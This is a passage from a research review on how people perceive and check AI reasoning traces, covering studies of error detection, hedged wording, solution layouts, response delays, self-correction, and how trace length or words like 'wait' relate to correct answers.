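Readers both missed the error and gave a high rating (5 or more for agreement or trust) in 27.5% of omission cases, about twice as often as with contradictions (14.5%) or invented details (13.0%). An appendix table gives a rate of 35% to 42% for omissions, depending on the verdict. The two sets of numbers can't both be right, but omissions have the highest rate in each.

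### Confident wording

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning by swapping a few words, which barely changed its length. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident version used phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

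Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize reasoning less. They describe the detection rates for the three tones as averages across the three kinds of flaw, but the tone rates average 46%, while the rates for the three flaws average 58%. The tone average is close to the 48% average for all four conditions, so the tone figures almost certainly include intact reasoning, where reporting an error is a mistake.

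The drop from 47.0% to 40.5% could therefore include fewer false alarms as well as fewer catches. People probably did catch fewer errors, because the researchers found that tone had the strongest effect on omissions. But without a false-alarm rate for each tone, the result shows only that confident wording made people less inclined to report an error. It may not have made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

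The lack of any effect on trust differs from Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer of it. Their participants judged answers to factual questions that many of them could not check. Most people can form their own opinion about a moral scene, so they may depend less on how sure the AI sounds.

### Six layouts for the same solution

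Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of a solution affects how well people find errors in it. Their 50 participants came from university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and questions that combine facts from several documents, and it wrote each solution in six layouts:

- Plain step-by-step text, which the model wrote after the prompt "Let's think step by step".
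- Plan-and-Solve, which sets out a plan and then carries it out.
- Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- A direct answer with little or no working.
- Several alternative solutions, with the final answer decided by a vote.
- A solution adapted from a general template for that type of problem.

GPT-5 wrote all of this text as its visible answer, not as its hidden raw trace. The researchers planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Each student saw one problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without. For each layout, they picked the step that contained the error, chose "No error" or said they couldn't tell.

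| Layout | Found the right step | False alarms | Named most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 students |
| Least-to-Most | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 students |
| Alternatives with a vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 students |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 students |
| Plan-and-Solve | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 students |
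| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 students |

The other five students saw no difference in helpfulness. Each student judged three solutions in the layout with a vote, so its counts are larger.

Students rarely mistook a flawed solution for a correct one. For 92% to 96% of the flawed solutions, depending on the layout, they either picked a step as the error or said they couldn't determine where the error was. The layouts differed in how often students picked the step that contained the error.

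The first column counts only cases in which a student picked a step. If it also included students who saw no error or couldn't say where it was, the localization rates would be 88% for plain text (21 of 24), 73% for Least-to-Most (19 of 26) and 50% for Plan-and-Solve (12 of 24). Plain text would still rank first, with a larger lead over Least-to-Most.

### How few trials lie behind the comparison

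The difference in false alarms is too small to support any conclusion. Plain text had two and Plan-and-Solve had five, each out of 26. If the layouts were equally prone to false alarms, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 42% of the time (Fisher's exact test), or about 24% for plain text and Least-to-Most. The comparison also mixes different tasks, because only Least-to-Most and the template layout had planted errors in the fact questions. Intact plain texts therefore came from fact questions more often than intact Least-to-Most texts did.

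The gap in localization between plain text (21 of 22) and Plan-and-Solve (12 of 21) is much less likely to be chance (p = 0.004 by the same test). However, the test treats every judgment as independent, but the researchers planted errors in only six texts in each format, so about four students saw each one. Two or three awkwardly placed errors could have produced most of the gap.

Plan-and-Solve is especially prone to this problem. If the plan contains a wrong number and a later step uses it, a student could reasonably point to either place, but only one counts as correct. Plan-and-Solve errors also seem to have been hard to interpret. After picking a step, students chose the type of error from a list. None of the 12 who found the right step in Plan-and-Solve chose the intended type, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain text.

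The students were fairly good at recognizing which layouts helped them locate errors, even though many of them named a different one as most helpful overall. For finding where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose Least-to-Most and 10 chose plain text, the two layouts in which students did best. Asked which layout made wrong steps easiest to detect, 16 chose plain text, more than chose any other. Lim and colleagues emphasize that the layouts people preferred were not the ones that helped them most. Plan-and-Solve fits this description, since it came first in the overall vote and next to last in localization, but it beat plain text by only two votes.

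The students' high detection rates are probably close to a best case. The arithmetic was short enough for anyone to redo, and students who had already seen the same problem in another layout could notice that a number had changed. About half of the solutions in most layouts contained errors, and students had to answer a question about errors every time. A chatbot user usually sees one solution and has no particular reason to suspect it.

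### From four steps to thousands of words

The solutions in the layout experiment averaged fewer than four steps. He, Li and colleagues collected 1,236 long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025). These traces averaged 4,418 tokens, very roughly 3,300 words, which would take about 14 minutes to read at 240 words per minute. The longest had more than 13,000 tokens.

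No published experiment appears to have planted errors in raw traces of this length and asked ordinary users to find them. The closest evidence comes from experts who label errors so that researchers can test whether AI models find the same ones. Unlike users, these experts often know before they start that something went wrong.

Even so, the work is slow and expensive. He and colleagues hired people with relevant master's degrees or doctorates. They considered it too difficult to label every step of a long trace, so they had GPT-4 divide each trace into an average of 16 sections and summarize each section. Three people labeled each trace and two more reviewed the labels, at a cost of about $15 per trace. By comparison, participants in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues could earn at most $5 for judging eight answers. The experts also judged that 27% of the reasoning they had to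 read was of no use in reaching the right answer.

Two other projects show that checking a model's work carefully takes far longer than the minute a user might spend glancing at a trace. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators reviewed logs of AI agents, which record each action as well as the model's text. A first pass through a log took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to almost two hours. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours altogether labeling models' solutions to difficult problems step by step.

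### Whether experts agree on where the error is

Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently label the same 18 physics solutions, which were tidy answers in numbered steps rather than raw traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step of the first error. Counting neighboring steps as a match raised agreement to 64%.

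Agreement can be even lower for long agent logs. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step at which a failed task first went wrong. Pairs of students chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports better agreement on one set of long logs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.674 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Its annotators started with details of how the task had failed and a model's suggestions. These may have helped them find the error, but the shared suggestions could also have led them to choose the same step.

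It is easier to judge whether readers have located an error when researchers planted it and know where it is. Experts may disagree about which step contains a model's own mistake, so a user who picks another step isn't necessarily wrong. Asking only whether the trace contains an error gives a more dependable score, but readers who object to the wrong thing also get credit.

Users who know reasoning models well do try to check traces. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users before designing a tool that flags suspect steps, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. Because the sample was small and chosen for experience, the result is weak evidence about other users.

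### Mistakes that the model later repairs

The planted errors were also never corrected later in the trace, though such corrections are common in raw traces. In the jacket problem, for example, the model first got 79.20 and then corrected it. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers notice these corrections, or whether seeing the mistake makes them doubt a correct answer.

Annotators have trouble even deciding whether a mistake counts as an error if the model later corrects it. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and may abandon it. The researchers decided to count the first false statement as an error even if it is later corrected. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* had instructions to skip mistakes that the model later corrects. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts the mistake as wrong but the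 steps that correct it as right. A reader who reported the 79.20 in the jacket problem would have found an error under Yeadon and colleagues' rule but raised a false alarm under the one in *TRAJDEBUG*.

The choice of rule affects what a reader should conclude from finding a mistake. In the main study by Yeadon and colleagues, 107 of 237 physics solutions contained an error, and 83 of those had a wrong final answer. The other 24 had the right answer. Eight of the errors in these 24 were in an abandoned line of thought or were later corrected, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. Most of the rest were side remarks or slips that did not affect the result.

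When one of these solutions contained an error, its answer was wrong 78% of the time, so an error was a fairly good reason to doubt the answer. An error is probably a weaker reason for doubt in a raw trace, where models try and abandon many more ideas. A reader who finds a false statement early in a 3,000-word trace has to keep reading to learn whether the model corrected it, and may reject a right answer by stopping there.

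## Hesitation, self-correction and pauses as signs of care

A reader who sees "Wait, the shop took 10% off the old price, not off 72" could conclude that the model makes mistakes, or that it checks its work. Researchers have studied how people react to pauses, doubts and corrections from AI systems, but mostly with staged delays and scripted lines instead of real traces.

Four easily confused cues can all look like careful thought, but they affect people differently. The first is the time a long trace takes to appear. The second is the correction of an error, such as the change from 79.20 to 80 in the jacket trace. The third is a stated intention, such as "Let me check". The fourth is an admission of uncertainty, as in the hospital trace, when the model assumed that a number referred to nurses.

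### Time spent

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of waiting on its own. In the study, 240 American adults each used GPT-4o for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker who can't focus at home. Participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each response, and the rest appeared at the same speed for everyone. During the wait they saw only a pulsing cursor, with no "thinking" label.

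People who waited 2 seconds rated the responses 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, while those who waited 9 seconds rated them 6.09 and those who waited 20 rated them 6.11. The 2-second group also found the responses slightly less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The groups did not differ detectably in trust, in the number of prompts they sent, or in how often they copied the AI's text.

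The effect on thoughtfulness is about a third of a point, and the evidence for it is only fair. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, so a strict correction would require a p-value of about 0.007. The thoughtfulness result is right at that threshold (p = 0.007), and the usefulness result does not meet it (p = 0.028). The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra waiting in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each.

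Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its effect, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had failed. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* quotes Tan as saying that a short pause "can signal care and deliberation", which fits the ratings, but people who saw more care did not report more trust.

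Watching the text appear has a much larger effect. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. To save money, the site reused, at random, some answers that the same model had already given to the same question. New answers appeared gradually over a median of 4.3 seconds, while reused answers appeared in a median of 0.3 seconds.

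Reusing an answer lowered its chance of winning a vote by about 26 percentage points, not counting ties. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also found 265 texts that had received votes both when visitors watched them appear and when they appeared at once. The same texts won 57% of their votes in the first case and 29% in the second. In the optional labels voters could attach to their choice, they called the texts incorrect 7 percentage points more often, and superficial 12 points more often, when they appeared at once. Many of the questions were as simple as naming the capital of France, so voters could hardly have needed the animation to judge the answers.

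Contrast with an answer still being written next to it explains only part of the penalty for reused answers, because they also drew fewer thumbs-up when both answers on the screen were reused. People may see gradual text as a sign of effort or just find it easier to follow, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Once text was appearing gradually, answers that took longer because the model providers' systems were congested won no more votes across 324,029 conversations. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling did lower the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 points, from a baseline of about 22%. Similarly, in an older experiment by Buell and Norton, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, people valued a travel website more when it displayed its search while they waited, but longer waits did not make them value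 it more.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite work by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate, apparently because they expected prediction to be easy for a computer. Users may take a pause as a sign of thought before personal advice, but as a fault before a simple sum.

The waiting experiment best matches a reasoning model with a closed thinking panel, although such a panel usually has a label. Tan and colleagues cite another study in which a message like "Analyzing your request..." increased trust during a pause, so a labeled wait could have a stronger effect than the one they measured. The voting data better match a raw trace that streams onto the screen. They suggest that a live trace could make an answer seem better even to someone who barely reads it, as when watching o1 work won over OpenAI's early audiences. Nobody seems to have tested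 this by comparing the same trace streamed live and kept behind a closed panel.

### Stated uncertainty

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check simple factual claims with an AI's help. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each participant saw six answers, each with a short step-by-step rationale. Half of the rationales contained an error. The researchers also varied the last sentence, which expressed confidence ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), expressed doubt ("I'm somewhat hesitant...") or was left out.

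| Last sentence of the rationale | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.14 | 5.96 | 96% |
| None | 3.97 | 5.59 | 91% |
| Doubtful | 3.75 | 5.31 | 84% |

A single doubtful sentence lowered trust in the information compared with no such sentence, and the difference from a confident sentence was clearer. Acceptance fell from 91% to 84%, but each person made only two decisions per type of sentence, so the drop amounts to about ten decisions out of 136.

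Whether this drop was good depends on which answers people rejected. In the Miami example, the answer ("No") is right even when the rationale places Miami in California. If the other questions followed this pattern, the doubtful sentence only made people reject right answers more often. The sentence also didn't help people spot flawed rationales, because it appeared equally often with sound and flawed ones. Doubt expressed in a real model's output might be more useful. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

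Participants did respond to the errors, accepting 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. Sun and colleagues also say that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but their experiment can't support this because all participants could see a rationale.

The researchers also varied when the rationale appeared. Some people saw it with the answer, some after a short delay, and some only if they clicked a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, and neither trust nor acceptance differed significantly between the groups. With about 23 people per group, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The result is also compatible with the French voting data, because Sun and colleagues delayed only the rationale, while the French site changed how the answer itself appeared.

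A raw trace seldom ends with a clear statement of how reliable it is. Doubts more often appear throughout, in words like "maybe" and "hmm", and the final answer may omit them. The test of tone by Park and colleagues is closer to this because they spread hedges through the reasoning, and trust did not detectably change. A plain statement of doubt at the end therefore probably affects trust more than the same doubt spread over several paragraphs, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

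### Hesitant speech and edited typing

A speaker who pauses or says "um" suggests difficulty without saying that the answer may be wrong. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people took turns with a voice agent naming objects on a grid. Some participants heard recordings that began with "uh" or "um", and the others heard fluent ones. The analysis covered 56 people, who rated the agent before and after the game.

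Ratings of competence and dependability fell sharply for the fluent agent (p < 0.001) but stayed the same for the hesitant one. Hesitation seems to have prevented the disappointment people felt with the fluent agent, but it didn't make the agent seem more competent than they had expected. Ratings of human-likeness did not differ significantly between the two agents, so the simple explanation that "um" makes a machine seem human, and therefore capable, doesn't fit well.

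The evidence on hesitation in typing is less favorable. In a pilot study reported in *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024), people chatted about their hobbies with three versions of a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. One typed quickly, one paused as it typed, and one paused and edited its text on screen. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Only 11 of the 20 people recruited provided usable data.

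The version that only paused was rated least human-like, averaging 1.7 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the fast version and 2.9 for the one that also edited. Six of the 11 people preferred the version that edited, three preferred the fast one, and two preferred the one that only paused. If people had chosen at random, a given version would get at least six votes about 12% of the time. Zhou and Hu say the results support their hypotheses about editing, but they report that the differences were not statistically significant.

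The software chose words at random to delete, insert or replace with a synonym, so most edits corrected nothing of substance. Participants still described this version as "smarter" and, according to the researchers, valued its ability to correct errors. One person found the imitation of human typing "creepy". The chatbot also wrote new replies in each conversation, and many complaints were about repetitive or irrelevant content, so the typing may not explain the differences that did appear.

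These experiments are weak evidence about how readers respond to "hmm" and "wait" in a trace. In a conversation, listeners hear a speaker hesitate once or twice per turn, for example by saying "um" before naming a hammer. A raw trace may contain dozens of such words, and the reader knows that a machine wrote them.

### Repair of an error

Participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they liked seeing an AI correct itself, but the experiment didn't include a proper correction. The flawed Miami rationale comes closest. It places the city in California and then, after "Despite that", on the Atlantic, without withdrawing the false statement. Several participants said inconsistencies like this made them more suspicious.

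Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, studied a correction that a chatbot acknowledged. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favorite food. Drew then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a web page or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

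| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Drop in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. People rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. The statistical tests appear to cover only 102 of the 120 people, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

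Sen and Lee's design can't support their conclusion that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Participants rated Drew's credibility only at the end, and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake, so self-correction may have damaged it, just less than the other two methods did. Sen and Lee cite an earlier study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and capable than agents that made none.

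Participants' comments help explain why they viewed self-correction favorably. Some saw it as honesty, and others as proof that Drew was improving. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had not learned anything.

Drew's users had time to believe the claim about spinach before they learned that it was false. In the jacket trace, by contrast, the model writes 79.20 and withdraws it in the next sentence, before giving the user any answer. The user therefore has less to forgive, and perhaps less reason to admire the model's honesty. A long trace may also contain many corrections, and Sen and Lee note that they tested only one. After seeing ten, a reader might reasonably wonder how many errors the model had missed.

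### Statements of intent

A chat product may also show what a model intends to do. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. For five seconds before the advice appeared, one group saw a "thinking" panel that expressed emotional support, such as an aim to offer a "safe and supportive environment", and a second group saw one that stressed expertise, such as a reliance on "evidence-based strategies". A third group saw no panel.

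| | No thinking shown | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

GPT-4o wrote the final advice from the same instructions in every group, so differences in the ratings are unlikely to come from the advice. The supportive panel made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the expertise panel or no panel did. The expertise panel raised the score for understanding and trust compared with no panel, but only one of the four statements on that scale is about trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one group had just read a claim to expertise.

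People who saw no panel also had no five-second pause, so comparing them with people who saw one can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the wait. Several participants mentioned the time as a sign of effort. But the two panels lasted equally long, so the supportive wording must explain why that panel scored higher for emotional responsiveness than the expertise panel. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.047).

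The panel showed a statement of values that GPT-4o wrote in response to a separate prompt, which in one group included an instruction to stress reliable knowledge. The statement did not describe how the model produced its advice, yet one participant said that the "thoughts" affirmed that the chatbot had used reliable sources. Others were disappointed when a promising panel led to a single sentence of ordinary advice, and said the effort it showed didn't match the result.

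These statements resemble some trace summaries more than raw traces. OpenAI's sample summary for the capital of France also includes a stated intention to be clear and direct, and the short labels in chat apps, such as "planning" or "evaluating", are similar. In a raw trace, "Let me check" usually comes with a calculation that the reader can inspect. The results of Cox and colleagues provide little evidence about the effect of stating an intention and then visibly carrying it out.

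### Why a correction and a hedge can have opposite effects

A hedge and a correction both reveal that something was difficult, but a hedge leaves the doubt unresolved. "72 is 90% of the old price, so the answer is 80" corrects the earlier mistake about 79.20, whereas the doubt in "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question" still applies to the final answer. A delay has also ended by the time the answer arrives, and it contains no words that cast doubt on the answer. People can therefore see delay as effort and correction as honesty, while an unresolved doubt gives them a reason to hesitate before accepting the answer.

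This explanation fits the experiments, though none of them tested it. The results may also appear to conflict partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. The delay changed ratings of thoughtfulness and usefulness but had no detectable effect on trust. Sun and colleagues measured whether people accepted an answer, which the studies of Drew, the voice agent and personal advice did not. A cue may make a model look careful without making people more likely to accept what it writes. The baselines also differed, since the doubtful sentence lowered trust compared with no such sentence, whereas self-correction raised trust only compared with correction by someone else.

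In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage people to see a model as something that thinks. They argue that people then see it as something they could defer to, but defer only if they also believe it knows more than they do. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

The studies above partly support this distinction. People who saw the expertise panel often compared the chatbot to a search engine or a textbook, yet they gave it the highest scores for understanding and trust. Hesitation neither lowered the voice agent's competence ratings nor made it seem more human. An AI can thus seem authoritative without seeming human, and it may not need to seem human for people to rely on it. Lack and colleagues go further and recommend discouraging people from asking models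 for reasons at all. That is a strong recommendation to make without data on whether such phrases lead readers to accept more wrong answers.

### An experiment that would isolate the markers

No published experiment appears to have removed only the deliberation markers from a trace while keeping its content fixed. In the jacket trace, this would mean changing "Wait, the shop took 10% off the old price, not off 72" to "The shop took 10% off the old price, not off 72", and deleting "Let me check" while keeping the check that follows it. Both versions would contain the false start and the correction, so any difference in readers' judgments would come from the markers.

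To separate markers from repairs, researchers would need two more versions, one that cuts the false start that led to 79.20 but keeps "Let me check", and one that cuts both the false start and the markers. Every version should appear in the same way, preferably all at once, because the French voting data suggest that revealing text gradually affects judgments by itself. Half of the traces should lead to wrong answers, and readers should judge whether each answer is right before they rate how careful the model seems.

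If markers only persuade readers, they will raise both correct and false acceptance, lowering the threshold *c* and leaving d′ unchanged. If they direct readers to weak points in the reasoning, d′ will rise. Markers might also show which values the model has discarded. Without "Wait", 79.20 and 80 appear side by side, and readers may see a contradiction, as people did with the Miami rationale. The experiment should therefore test whether readers can tell which value the model settled on. If removing the markers makes readers worse at this, the markers help them follow the reasoning, even if they also make the model look careful.

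*Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that reopens the problem from one that introduces a double-check after the model has reached its solution. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also finds the word both before and after models settle on an answer. A good set of traces for a reader study would include both uses, so that researchers could see whether readers respond to them differently.

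Such a study would have to be much larger than the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. Readers there accepted about 54% of wrong answers with a raw trace. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ in a rate *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

judgments per version = 2 × 7.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

For *p* = 0.54 and a change of 5 percentage points, this comes to about 1,560 judgments of wrong answers per version. Palod and colleagues had about 100 per display. Suppose a study compares only the original traces and the versions without markers, and each reader judges 16 answers, including four wrong ones in each version. The study would need about 390 readers. Detecting a 10-point change would take only about 100 readers, but wording often had a smaller effect than that in earlier experiments.

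## What a trace reveals about whether the answer is right

Some readers take a long wait or a visible correction as a sign of care. This helps them only if careful-looking traces end in right answers more often than other traces. Researchers can test this without readers by collecting many traces, grading the final answers, and comparing the traces that led to right answers with those that led to wrong ones. If a feature is equally common in both groups, no reader could use it to tell whether an answer is right.

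### How to score a cue

These studies often report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the same measure as the AUC in the studies of human confidence, but computed from a feature of the trace instead of a person's rating.

Suppose a model writes two traces that end in right answers, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens long, and two that end in wrong answers, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long. There are four ways to pair a right trace with a wrong one. The right trace is shorter in three of them, all except 3,000 against 2,000, so shortness has an AUROC of 0.75 as a cue that the answer is right.

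A cue with only two values, such as whether every step is valid, produces many ties, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC then simplifies to

AUROC = ½ × (share of right answers with the cue + share of wrong answers without it)

### Long traces and hard problems

DeepSeek-R1's right answers tend to follow shorter traces than its wrong answers do. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe a "sweet spot" for each problem, a range of trace lengths in which R1 is most accurate. With longer traces, its answers were right substantially less often. R1 also tends to return to approaches it has already considered, so a longer trace doesn't necessarily contain more ideas.

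Difficulty complicates comparisons of trace length across problems, because hard problems tend to produce both longer traces and more errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on each of 100 easy problems and gets 90 right, then writes 4,000 tokens on each of 100 hard problems and gets 40 right. Its wrong traces average about 3,570 tokens and its right ones about 1,920, and length predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.77. But the hard problems' traces are all the same length, so length can't help anyone tell the 40 right answers from the 60 wrong ones.

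Readers can learn from a long trace that a question was hard for the model, but only if they didn't already know that when they asked.

Researchers compare several attempts at the same problem to remove the effect of difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tested two small models trained on R1's output, with ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that shorter traces were associated with higher accuracy on the same question.

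Runs that never finish could account for some of a gap like this. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counting. The median trace that returned no number was about 6,400 tokens long, and nearly all such traces had hit the length limit. On counts beyond the models' usual capacity, the median trace was about 2,700 tokens long for wrong numbers and 2,100 for right ones. A user who gets no answer can't be misled by it, so the smaller gap, between wrong and right numbers, matters more to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

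How well length predicts correctness also depends on the type of question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. In all eight models, the AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 outside the original domain. On one mathematics benchmark, length worked equally well for models with and without reasoning training, so the link between length and correctness is not specific to reasoning models.

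Even a signal with an AUROC of 0.9 would be hard for a user to apply. A researcher can rank hundreds of traces by length, but a user normally sees only one and doesn't know what length is typical for that model and kind of question. Typical length differed more than fourfold between the models in Young's test, so a 2,000-token trace could be unusually long for one model and unusually short for another. *U-Space* (2026) found substantial overlap between the lengths of right and wrong traces and concluded that length alone is not enough to judge a single answer.

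Readers who rely on their experience with people may misjudge what a trace's length means. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models, including R1, on the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, partly because some people gave up early, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The pattern was similar on a second task, intuitive reasoning, where traces that led to right answers were about 28% shorter than those that led to wrong answers on the same question. The result for a third task depended on how Wang set up the comparison, and each model made only five to eight errors on it.

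Wang had only one attempt per model at each question, so these comparisons are between different models on the same puzzle. Still, they suggest that taking a long time is weaker evidence of thoroughness in a reasoning model than in a colleague.

### Where "wait" appears

*Oops, Wait* tested which words go with right and wrong answers in R1-32B (a smaller model trained on R1's output) and QwQ-32B, using questions from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible next word at the start of each new paragraph. For R1-32B, "wait" had an average probability of 15.4% in traces with right answers and 25.8% in traces with wrong ones. "Alternatively" rose from 3.7% to 9.0%, while "therefore" fell from 4.1% to 1.6%. The comparison is between traces from different problems, so difficulty could explain much of this.

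To find out what "wait" does within a trace, the researchers cut traces off at successive points and measured the probability of the right answer. When the model's final answer was right, this probability usually jumped at some point. They counted any "wait" before the jump as rethinking and any after it as double-checking.

In s1.1-32B, a model trained on only about 1,000 examples of reasoning, few early uses of "wait" led straight to a solution. Just 1.6% came shortly before a rise of nearly 100 points. R1-32B, which was trained on about 800,000 examples, was about four times as likely as s1.1-32B to follow an early "wait" with a rise of more than 80 points. The same word can therefore be a better sign of progress in one model than in another.

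Much of a trace may come after the model has settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science questions. After each sentence of a trace, the researchers made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace and gpt-oss after 43% to 68%, depending on the benchmark. Phrases expressing doubt or rechecking were common after the boundary, but they had little or no effect on the final answer.

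The analysis excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a trace. For those questions, the entire trace is text written after the model could have answered, so such text probably makes up an even larger share of traces across all questions.

The researchers also tested the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss's traces. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first test they also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no intact text to recover from. In the second test, it still had all the earlier reasoning.

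A late "let me double-check" is therefore weak evidence that the check could have changed the answer. This applies to wrong answers too, because the boundary marks where the model's answer becomes fixed, whether or not it is correct.

Backtracking late in a trace, where a model abandons its current approach, may still be a sign that the answer is wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) studied backtracking on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. By one of the study's definitions, 93% to 96% of traces with right answers and almost 100% of those with wrong answers contained some backtracking. Its timing was more informative. In the last stretch of the trace, the probability of backtracking was 4% to 5% when the answer was right and 21% to 25% when it was wrong. On the 2025 exam, the figures were about 3% and 13% to 15%.

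Late backtracking and late double-checking may look similar in a trace. A model that changes its approach near the end may not have found a convincing solution, while one that rechecks a settled answer may just be following a habit from training. The backtracking results also compare different problems, so part of the difference may again come from how hard the problems are.

### What happens without the markers

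If words like "wait" were essential to good reasoning, blocking them should make a model less accurate. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested this on two small models trained on R1's output, blocking a list of such markers as the models wrote. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were right, with markers allowed and then blocked.

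| Model | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | AIME 2024 | GSM8K (school arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.0 → 28.5 | 7.7 → 8.9 | 15.1 → 10.1 | 78.6 → 75.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.7 → 66.0 | 38.7 → 41.5 | 21.6 → 23.4 | 91.2 → 89.5 |

Blocking markers such as "wait" changed accuracy by a few points in either direction. The models went on checking and revising their work using different words. So a trace without "wait" may still contain real checks, and a reader who looks only for that word will miss them.

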